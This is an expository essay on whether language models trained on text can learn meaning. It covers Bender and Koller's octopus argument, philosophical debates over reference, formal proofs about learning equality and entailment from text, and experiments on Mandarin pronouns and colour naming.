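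In one thought experiment, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub but never sees what any program does when it runs. Testers then give it a program and ask for the output. In another, a model trains on English text and, separately, on a large collection of photographs with no captions. Testers then show it a picture and ask how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that both tests are unfair because, in their view, the training data lacks the meaning.

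### The octopus test

In their best-known example, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and gradually learns to predict B's replies. One day it feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

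The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't try the design. It replies, "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A described similar-sounding things. A may find this a sensible reply, but Bender and Koller think A supplies the meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no useful answer and would fail the Turing test here.

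### Missing meaning and useless replies

The story contains two claims that need separate evidence: the octopus has not learned what the words mean, and its replies will eventually fail A. Bender and Koller infer the second from the first, writing that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020) quotes messages from the conference where they presented the paper. Koller wrote that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose such a system, while Bender cared less about whether the octopus could fool A than about what its training lacked.

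The claim about replies is easier to test by experiment than the claim about meaning. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, an early language model, the words "Three plus five equals". Four of its five continuations gave a number (seven, six, ten and five), and none was right. They argued that such arithmetic was beyond any pure language model. GPT-2's advice about the bear included punching it and running to the store.

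That prediction soon failed. The blogger Gwern Branwen gave several of the prompts to GPT-3, a larger model that also learned by predicting text. Michael reports that it got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about bears. He doubts that the advice shows much, because recalling National Park Service advice differs from finding a new solution with the sticks at hand.

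GPT-2's failures were weak evidence too, because a model trained to continue web text produces likely text, which may not be true or helpful. Michael gives the example of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. For "A robin is not a ___", its top two suggestions were "robin" and "bird". BERT might still contain the information that robins are birds, since it wasn't trained to make true statements.

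Models now give useful answers to much harder questions, such as Chandra and colleagues' physics problems. But current models learn from more than text, so GPT-3 is a better test of what a system can learn from text alone. No list of successes can refute the general claim either, because the claim is only that the system would fail some test.

Bender and Koller also argue that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. They treat memorising as the only alternative to understanding. A calculator correctly answers sums it has never stored, but most people would not say it understands them.

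Bender and Koller could deny that a text-only model had learned any meaning even if it replied usefully in every new situation. They consider a similar case in translation, where some models learn from separate texts in two languages without any translated examples. They suggest that if these models became as accurate as models trained on translations, this would show that accurate translation does not require understanding. If they said the same about useful replies, no result on a text-based test could count against their argument, but they would have to give up their prediction that a system's replies will reveal that it has not learned meaning.

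In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) criticise the assumption that language models cannot be linguistically competent because they are statistical models that learn from strings. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't depend on that assumption, because it is about what the training data leaves out and would apply to any kind of learner.

### How much can text reveal about the world?

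The Java example has an obvious gap because code on GitHub includes *unit tests*, short checks that a function gives the right output. For example, a test might state that `add(2, 3)` equals 5. Programmers mostly keep tests that pass, so the tests contain evidence of what the code does.

Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn the meaning of Java from unit tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They count that as partial grounding. It isn't clear why the system would need this help. A model will predict the next characters of a test better if it can work out what the function returns, so ordinary training already favours that ability.

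Java is an easy case, because Bender and Koller define a program's meaning as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and people can write both down. English is harder, because many of its words refer to physical objects, such as coconuts, that a text file can't contain. But English text includes many statements about coconuts, and a system could look for an account of the world that explains why people write them.

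*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) compares this with astronomy. Astronomers worked out how the planets move without being able to touch them, and Kepler relied largely on observations Tycho Brahe had already collected. The octopus could likewise consider many theories of life above the sea and choose the simplest one that explained the messages. But astronomers knew their numbers recorded positions in the sky, and they had seen other objects move. The octopus would have to work out what its data was about as well as how to explain it. Guerzhoy concludes only that there is no clear reason to think this is impossible in principle.

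The linguist Chris Potts is more confident. In Luohan Academy's *AI language models have large gaps to address*, he sees a lot of evidence that models are learning to map words to the concepts people use, though this would not make them any more trustworthy. Michael thinks it is more useful to ask which abilities a system can acquire from text, since understanding has many parts and some may be much easier to learn than others.

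### Meaning as a pattern of relations

Another reply is to reject the definition of meaning as a link to something outside language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises an argument by Piantadosi and Hill that meaning arises from the relations between a system's internal states. Someone who knows that an uncle is a parent's brother, and that an uncle's children are one's cousins, knows much of what "uncle" means without having met one. Text is full of such relations, so a model could learn them.

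Bender and Koller answer that a network's internal states capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but would not enable anyone to build a coconut catapult. They argue that an account of meaning limited to relations within language ignores language's main function, which is to convey intents. The two sides partly use the word "meaning" differently, but they also disagree about how much these relations leave undetermined. For example, no one could tell from the relations between a model's answers that it had swapped "larger" and "smaller" throughout.

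A richer set of relations between words might narrow down what they refer to. According to Xie and Alanwar, Søgaard argues that a system can probably learn what words refer to from raw text, because the patterns in which words occur together are stable across languages and across media such as images. If the distances between 50 towns are irregular enough, a table of those distances with no town names can be matched to an unlabelled map of the towns in only one way. A system might similarly match words to photographs that nobody had labelled.

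This challenges Bender and Koller's assumption that a model trained separately on English text and photographs could not connect the two. Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances they measure between items become more similar. But a rough match could still confuse rope with string. The method also needs the photographs, because a system with only text has nothing to match its distances against.

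People blind from birth show how much language can convey about appearances. Xie and Alanwar report that blind people's knowledge of what animals look like mostly agrees with that of sighted people, except on colour. However, a blind person can touch a dog and hear it bark, so this is not evidence about a system with no senses.

### Can a model's words refer without its knowing to what?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) ask in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* whether the words a model produces are about anything. They imagine ants whose tracks happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks are not about anyone. In their second case, Luke, a logic student, reads the same sentence in a one-sentence article and sends it in a text message. His message is about Peano, even though Luke knows almost nothing else about him, and it is false because Gödel proved this.

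This example draws on the tradition of *externalism*. In Mandelkern and Linzen's version, what a word refers to depends on its history in a community of speakers, not on what the speaker knows or believes about the thing. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet they say something false if they point at an elm and call it a beech. If a model trains on Luke's article and repeats the sentence, its "Peano" has a similar history. Mandelkern and Linzen object to describing training data as mere form, because its words have "particular histories of referential use". They leave open whether a model belongs to the community in the way this kind of reference requires.

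They also point out that Bender and Koller asked a different question, about what a system can learn. Both pairs of researchers could be right, because a model's "elm" might refer to elms even if the model had not learned enough to identify one.

What it means to call a model's output correct depends on whether its words refer to anything. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, consider the false sentence "Peano taught in Bologna". If "Peano" refers to nobody when a model writes it, the sentence is false only because a reader takes it to be about Peano. Graders can still mark it wrong by reading it as ordinary English, but in that case they are judging their own interpretation.

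Baggio and Murphy accept the externalist argument, within limits, for names and for kinds of thing such as water, but they think it fails for many other words. It is hard to say what in the world the history of the word "democracy" would lead back to, or what place "here" refers to when a model uses it. They also say that words refer only when someone with intentions uses them, and models can't form intentions. They suggest that the character a model plays in a conversation, rather than the model itself, might count as a member of the community.

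*Language Models and Externalism* (Ostertag, 2025) objects that a word's history cannot settle what it refers to, even for "water". Wherever people have used the word for H₂O, oxygen was there too, because H₂O contains it. So history alone doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Ostertag adds that Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, thought that anyone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from.

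Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a weak version of this requirement, in which a speaker needs only an unspoken intention to follow the community's usage. Even small children have this intention, but Mandelkern and Linzen don't decide whether models do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, argue that models cannot plausibly have the right intentions and that their outputs therefore have no literal meaning. Koch uses a theory based on Kripke's to argue that the outputs do have literal meaning. Better test scores are unlikely to settle this dispute, because the two sides could agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it intends anything.

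### Systems that learn from more than text

Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained to predict text. They write that if the training data includes some form of grounding, a system could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the data represents people's intents. Leading models in 2026 also learn from images, people's judgements and the results of running code, so the argument does not show that they have failed to learn meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that since early 2023 models have come to handle more kinds of input and use tools more often.

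| Added training data | What it can teach | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Images with captions | Which words go with which sights | The model may learn to answer from the words alone |
| People's ratings of answers | Whether a reply gave people what they wanted | Raters may read sense into an empty reply, as A did with the octopus |
| Results of running code | What a program does | The results say little about things outside the computer |

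The results of running code supply exactly what the Java example left out. Images supply part of what the octopus lacked, but a model trained on them may still ignore them, as did the models that described pictures nobody had sent. Xie and Alanwar found a similar problem in a program that controls a robot. When only the written instruction identified the task, the robot followed it on 97% of trials. In scenes where the layout also identified the task, the program had learned to rely on the layout, and when the researchers swapped the instruction, the robot never followed the new one. A second program followed the swapped instruction 28% of the time, so the result depends on the training.

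Bender and Koller's evidence about children suggests that even pictures may not be enough to learn what words mean. They cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, although it combines pictures with speech. They also cite an experiment in which infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart by listening to a live speaker but not to recordings. In their view, children learn words by attending to the same thing as another person and working out what that person means. This is weaker evidence about machines, because the experiment tested sounds rather than meanings and a model might learn from data in ways that a child can't.

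Harnad requires more than captioned images. To ground its words, a system would have to recognise and deal with the things they refer to as well as a person can, so it would have to be a robot and not just a program that converses. If about 1,000 words are enough to define the rest, the robot would not need to handle everything it could talk about. It could learn "coconut" and "rope" by handling coconuts and rope, and "catapult" from a definition.

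## What has been proved about learning meaning from text?

To prove anything about learning meaning from text, researchers have to define meaning and specify what evidence the learner gets. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because they do this differently. Some have studied whether a learner can work out which expressions are equal, others whether it can tell which sentences follow from which, and others how well it can recover what a speaker intended.

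### Learning which expressions are equal

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked whether a learner could work out what code means from clues like the unit tests in Bender and Koller's Java example.

The proof concerns an imaginary learner that gets more help than any real text would give. The learner can make *assertion queries*, which ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the answers it receives are always correct. After any finite number of queries, it must stop and store a representation of each expression. A second program then receives two of these representations and a context, and must decide without making any queries whether the two expressions have the same value there. If the program is right for every pair in every context, the learner has *emulated* the language.

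Emulating a language is a weaker requirement than understanding it in Bender and Koller's sense. For example, a learner can know that 2+6 equals 5+3 without knowing that people use such sums to count coconuts. Xie and Alanwar compare learning from text to recovering the structure of a codebook. The learner learns which entries are similar and how they combine, but has to infer what each entry stands for from its neighbours.

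Merrill and colleagues call a language *strongly transparent* if each expression has the same value in every context where it makes sense. Simple arithmetic is an example, since 2+6 is 8 wherever it appears. They proved that a learner can emulate any such language as follows.

1. List every possible string of symbols in a fixed order, with the shortest first.
2. Take an expression, such as 2+6, and ask whether it has the same value as each string in turn.
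3. Stop at the first "yes" and store that string's position in the list.

The search for 2+6 stops at the string "8", and so does the search for 5+3, so both expressions get the same number. The search for 3+4 stops at "7", so that expression gets a different number. The second program only has to check whether two numbers match. Every search ends, because the list contains the expression itself. Because values never depend on context, two expressions that are equal in one context are equal in every context.

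This proves that emulation is possible but doesn't show that it is practical. Ten digits and a plus sign can already form about 26 billion strings of ten symbols.

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether ordinary training can achieve something similar. They invented a logic language with T (true), F (false) and symbols for "and", "or" and "not". They then trained a small model like GPT-2 on about 819 million sequences, each joining two sentences of the same truth value with an equals sign. A probe that read the model's internal numbers correctly identified whether two new sentences had the same value 98.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the training data left out examples that equated a sentence with itself, the probe did no better than chance.

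The team then changed the rules so that "not T" in one part of a sentence could reverse the meaning of T in another. The probe's accuracy fell to 79.9%, so values that depend on context made the language harder, but not impossible, to learn. A second kind of model, trained to fill in missing symbols, evaluated sentences correctly about 95% of the time in the original language but only at chance level in the altered one.

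### The hidden number

Merrill and colleagues also found a family of languages that no learner can emulate. Each language has a hidden number, *m*, which is either a whole number from zero upwards or infinity. Programs in the language contain a function that checks whether a visible number *n* is less than *m*. For any *n*, the learner can ask whether this function has the same value as "True". The proof that the learner must fail has four steps.

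1. Suppose *m* is infinite. Every *n* is less than *m*, so the answer to each of these queries is "yes".
2. The learner has to stop at some point. Suppose the largest *n* it tested was 1,000.
3. Now suppose *m* is 1,001 instead. Every number the learner tested is still less than *m*, so it gets the same answers and stores the same representations.
4. For *n* = 2,000, the correct answers differ, because 2,000 is less than infinity but not less than 1,001. The second program has the same information in both cases, so it gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them.

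More queries don't help, because *m* could always be just above the largest number tested.

The proof works only because *m* can be infinite. If *m* had to be finite, the learner could try 0, 1, 2 and so on until the answer changed, which would reveal *m*. Merrill and colleagues also point out that the problem disappears if *n* has a limit. If no program used a number above a million, about 20 queries would be enough, since each could halve the range of possible values.

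The difficulty isn't specific to text. Someone who ran the programs and watched their output would get the same yes-or-no answers as the learner, and couldn't rule out a larger *m* either. The proof therefore only weakly supports the octopus argument, in which the octopus fails because it has never seen the islands. In the hidden-number languages, more experience of the same kind wouldn't help, and someone would have to reveal *m*.

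*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) discusses a similar puzzle from Saul Kripke. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57. Their past answers fit addition, but also fit "quus", an invented operation that gives the usual sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Nothing in those answers shows which operation the person meant by "plus". According to Barman and colleagues, one difference between people and models is that other speakers keep correcting a person, while a benchmark is a fixed record of past judgements.

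They also report that models trained to add were nearly always right on sums of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. This is evidence that those models had not learned addition in general. Kripke's puzzle would remain even if the models had passed every test.

### What the counterexample leaves open

Emulation allows no mistakes. Suppose a learner tests numbers up to a million and then assumes that *m* is infinite. If *m* is two million, the learner will be wrong only about programs with an *n* of two million or more, so it will nearly always be right if such programs are rare. Merrill and colleagues leave approximate and probabilistic versions of emulation to future research.

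They also write that they have not proved anything about natural languages, though they expect English to be at least as hard to learn as code. Wu and colleagues proved that English is not strongly transparent, assuming that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts. "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false, even though both names refer to the same man.

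The proof that learners can emulate transparent languages therefore does not cover English. Emulating English may still be possible, because a learner can emulate some languages that are not transparent, such as the hidden-number languages when *m* has to be finite. Wu and colleagues probed GPT-2 and BERT for signs that they represented the difference between such sentences, and the probes did no better than chance. Those models are too old to show much about current ones.

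### Working out what follows from what

A year after the hidden-number proof, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) reached a more optimistic result in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They studied *entailment*, the relation between two sentences when the second is true whenever the first is. They argued that text contains evidence of entailment because people choose what to write partly for its meaning.

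Their simplest proof assumes that speakers pick sentences at random from those they believe. Suppose half of all speakers have one cat and half have two. At each step, a speaker with one cat either says "I have a cat" or stops, with equal probability. A speaker with two cats has a third option, "I have two cats".

| How the text begins | Probability |
|---|---|
| "I have two cats. I have two cats." | ½ × ⅓ × ⅓ = 5.6% |
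| "I have two cats. I have a cat." | ½ × ⅓ × ⅓ = 5.6% |
| "I have a cat. I have a cat." | ½ × ½ × ½ + ½ × ⅓ × ⅓ = 18.1% |
| "I have a cat. I have two cats." | ½ × ⅓ × ⅓ = 5.6% |

After "I have two cats", a speaker is as likely to say "I have a cat" as to repeat the first sentence, because anyone who can truthfully say one can also say the other. After "I have a cat", repetition is more likely than "I have two cats", because some of these speakers have only one. Merrill and colleagues proved that, for such speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when

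*p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*),

where *p*(*xy*) is the probability that a text begins with *x* followed by *y*. Someone who had never seen a cat could use this rule to learn that having two cats entails having one.

Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random, so the team also studied speakers who weigh the new information in a sentence against the effort of saying it. This follows a theory of conversation by the philosopher Paul Grice. For these speakers, the test for whether *x* entails *y* is

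*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$),

where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares adding *y* with stopping. On the right, *y* has just been said, so saying it again adds nothing. If the ratio on the left is the same, *y* adds nothing after *x* either. In a later correction, the researchers added that the test can also wrongly indicate entailment when two sentences nearly contradict each other.

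This is consistent with the hidden-number proof because the entailment tests need the exact probability of every text, which no finite collection can provide. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting how often texts occur would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3's training data contained. For ten-word sentences, it would take about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many.

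A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, so it might need less data. But the second test depends on how often people say the same sentence twice in a row. People rarely do this, so training does little to make the model's estimate of this probability accurate. Merrill and colleagues tried the test on an artificial language with seven utterances and simulated speakers. A simple statistical model trained on this language did better than chance at detecting whether one utterance entailed another.

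They also proved a more general result. Suppose any two different accounts of what entails what would lead people to write at least one text with a different probability. Then perfect knowledge of the probabilities is enough to determine which account is right. The proof doesn't give a method for finding that account, and there may be no method that a computer could carry out.

### The test on real language models

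In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the second test to real models, the largest of which was Llama 2 70B. On four standard entailment datasets, the score predicted entailment well above chance, and it generally worked better for models that were better at predicting text. But entailed sentences tended to have higher scores than other sentences, whereas the theory predicted lower ones.

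A likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory predicts. In samples of books, news, reviews and other writing, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. The researchers estimated that Grice's ideal speakers would produce at most about one such sentence in 20,000. One reviewer complained that a beer had come with a lemon in it, then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Other writers ended with a conclusion their earlier sentences had already implied. Errors in the models' probabilities could also explain the reversal.

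The researchers could see that the direction was wrong only because the datasets had labels. Someone with only text and the original formula would have ranked most kinds of sentence the wrong way round. Reversing the formula isn't always right, because the original direction worked better for sentences that tested "and" and "or". The experiment is good evidence that the probabilities of texts contain information about entailment, but it shows that extracting this information requires a better theory of how people write.

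Other proofs make different assumptions and reach different conclusions. In *Limits for Learning with Language Models*, Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) proved that language models cannot learn entailment and consistency as formal semantics defines them. They conclude that models have no formal guarantee of getting entailments right, though a model could still usually get them right. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives conditions under which next-token prediction can identify the hidden concepts behind a text, but acknowledges that one of these conditions is hard to verify in practice.

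### How much can one utterance reveal about a speaker's intention?

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) defines meaning as what the speaker intends. *M* stands for this meaning, *U* for the words of the utterance, and *C* for the context, which is everything else that speaker and listener share, including the earlier conversation and the people and things around them.

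Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the listener can work out who they mean. After dinner with a friend, a speaker might ask, in effect, "Have chewing gum?" The friend knows that this means "Do you have chewing gum?" Someone who reads only those words can't be sure whether it is about "you", "she" or "they". Cheng and Cotterell divide this uncertainty into two parts:

*H*(*M* | *U*) = *H*(*M* | *U*, *C*) + *I*(*M*; *C* | *U*).

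The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even in context, and the second is the part that context removes.

Fano's inequality turns the uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. If there are *K* possible meanings, the probability *p* of recovering the right one satisfies

*p* ≤ 1 − [*H*(*M* | *U*) − *h*(*p*)] / log₂(*K* − 1),

where *h* is the binary entropy function, as before. Since *p* is on both sides, Cheng and Cotterell find the highest value that fits by computer. Like any information ceiling, the limit holds however a model was trained.

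### Missing pronouns in Mandarin

Cheng and Cotterell tested this limit on 904,996 lines from Mandarin television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, either present or left out. The task was to identify the pronoun from 12 possibilities. They calculated an accuracy ceiling of 93% or 94% (the paper gives both). Choosing the pronoun that appears in the line, or "I" if none does, was right 85% of the time.

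They then used a random sample of 50,000 lines to train small networks to predict the pronoun from the internal numbers of each of six models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. The best results were barely above 85%. Three of the models had also learned from images, but here they received only the text.

About 80% of the lines contain their pronoun, so the other 20% are the hard ones. The simple rule gets about a quarter of those right, while an overall ceiling of 93% would allow a system to get about two-thirds right.

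But the true ceiling for these models could be higher than 93%. Cheng and Cotterell calculated that figure by counting only 13 different utterances, one for each pronoun and one for all the lines without a pronoun. They therefore treated a question about chewing gum and an apology as the same utterance if both left the pronoun out. The models saw the whole line, and its other words can help show who is meant, since a question is more likely to be about "you" and an apology about "I".

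A system that saw only those 13 categories probably couldn't reach 93%. It could do no better than always guessing the pronoun that people leave out most often. If that pronoun is "I", its best possible accuracy is 85%, the same as the simple rule's. The models' scores below 93% are therefore weak evidence about how much an utterance reveals. It is more informative that they hardly improved on the simple rule, although Cheng and Cotterell acknowledge that larger models might do better.

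### Naming colours

The second natural-language test used a game in which two people see the same three coloured squares. The speaker describes one of them, for example as "darkish red", and the listener has to pick it out. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly and had models estimate the colour from the description alone. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.2 of the true colour, with each of the three colour dimensions scaled from 0 to 1. All the models scored below the calculated ceiling of 70%.

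Colours vary continuously, so Cheng and Cotterell needed to turn the task into a choice among a limited number of answers. They chose reference colours at least twice the permitted error apart and asked which one was nearest to the target. Their proof assumes that any estimate within the permitted error has the same nearest reference colour as the target. This assumption is false when the target lies near the boundary between two reference colours.

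Suppose the reference colours are the four corners of a square whose sides are twice the permitted error. All the targets lie very close to the centre, with a quarter of them nearest to each corner, and the descriptions contain no information about which corner is nearest. A model that always answers "the centre" is within the permitted error every time. But nobody could name the nearest corner more than 25% of the time, so the formula gives a ceiling of 25% even though the model scores 100%.

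The 70% figure is therefore not a proved limit. It is also uncertain because it relies on a classifier. Most descriptions are too rare to count, so Cheng and Cotterell used the classifier to estimate how much uncertainty the descriptions leave. The general idea is still sound, since "purple" covers many shades and a reader can't tell from the word alone which one a speaker had in mind.

### From single utterances to conversations

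Cheng and Cotterell's limit for a finite set of meanings does not have this flaw, but it applies to single utterances without context. In practice, models usually read a whole conversation, and often documents or images too. If the line before "Have chewing gum?" was "I've run out", a model could infer that the missing pronoun is "you". Text can supply some of the context that the experiments withheld, but it can't show who the speaker was looking at unless someone mentions it. Cheng and Cotterell suggest that future research could measure how much added context helps.

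Cheng and Cotterell also conclude that "what one cannot represent, one cannot learn." But a native Mandarin speaker who read one subtitle on its own would also have to guess a missing pronoun. Cheng and Cotterell assume that people can recover the pronoun when they have the whole scene, but the models were given no scene. So a model's failure to identify the pronoun doesn't show that it hasn't learned what Mandarin words mean.

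Recovering an intention is also only part of understanding language. Someone who finds a note reading "Meet me here tomorrow" can understand the sentence without knowing who wrote it, where "here" is or which day the writer meant.
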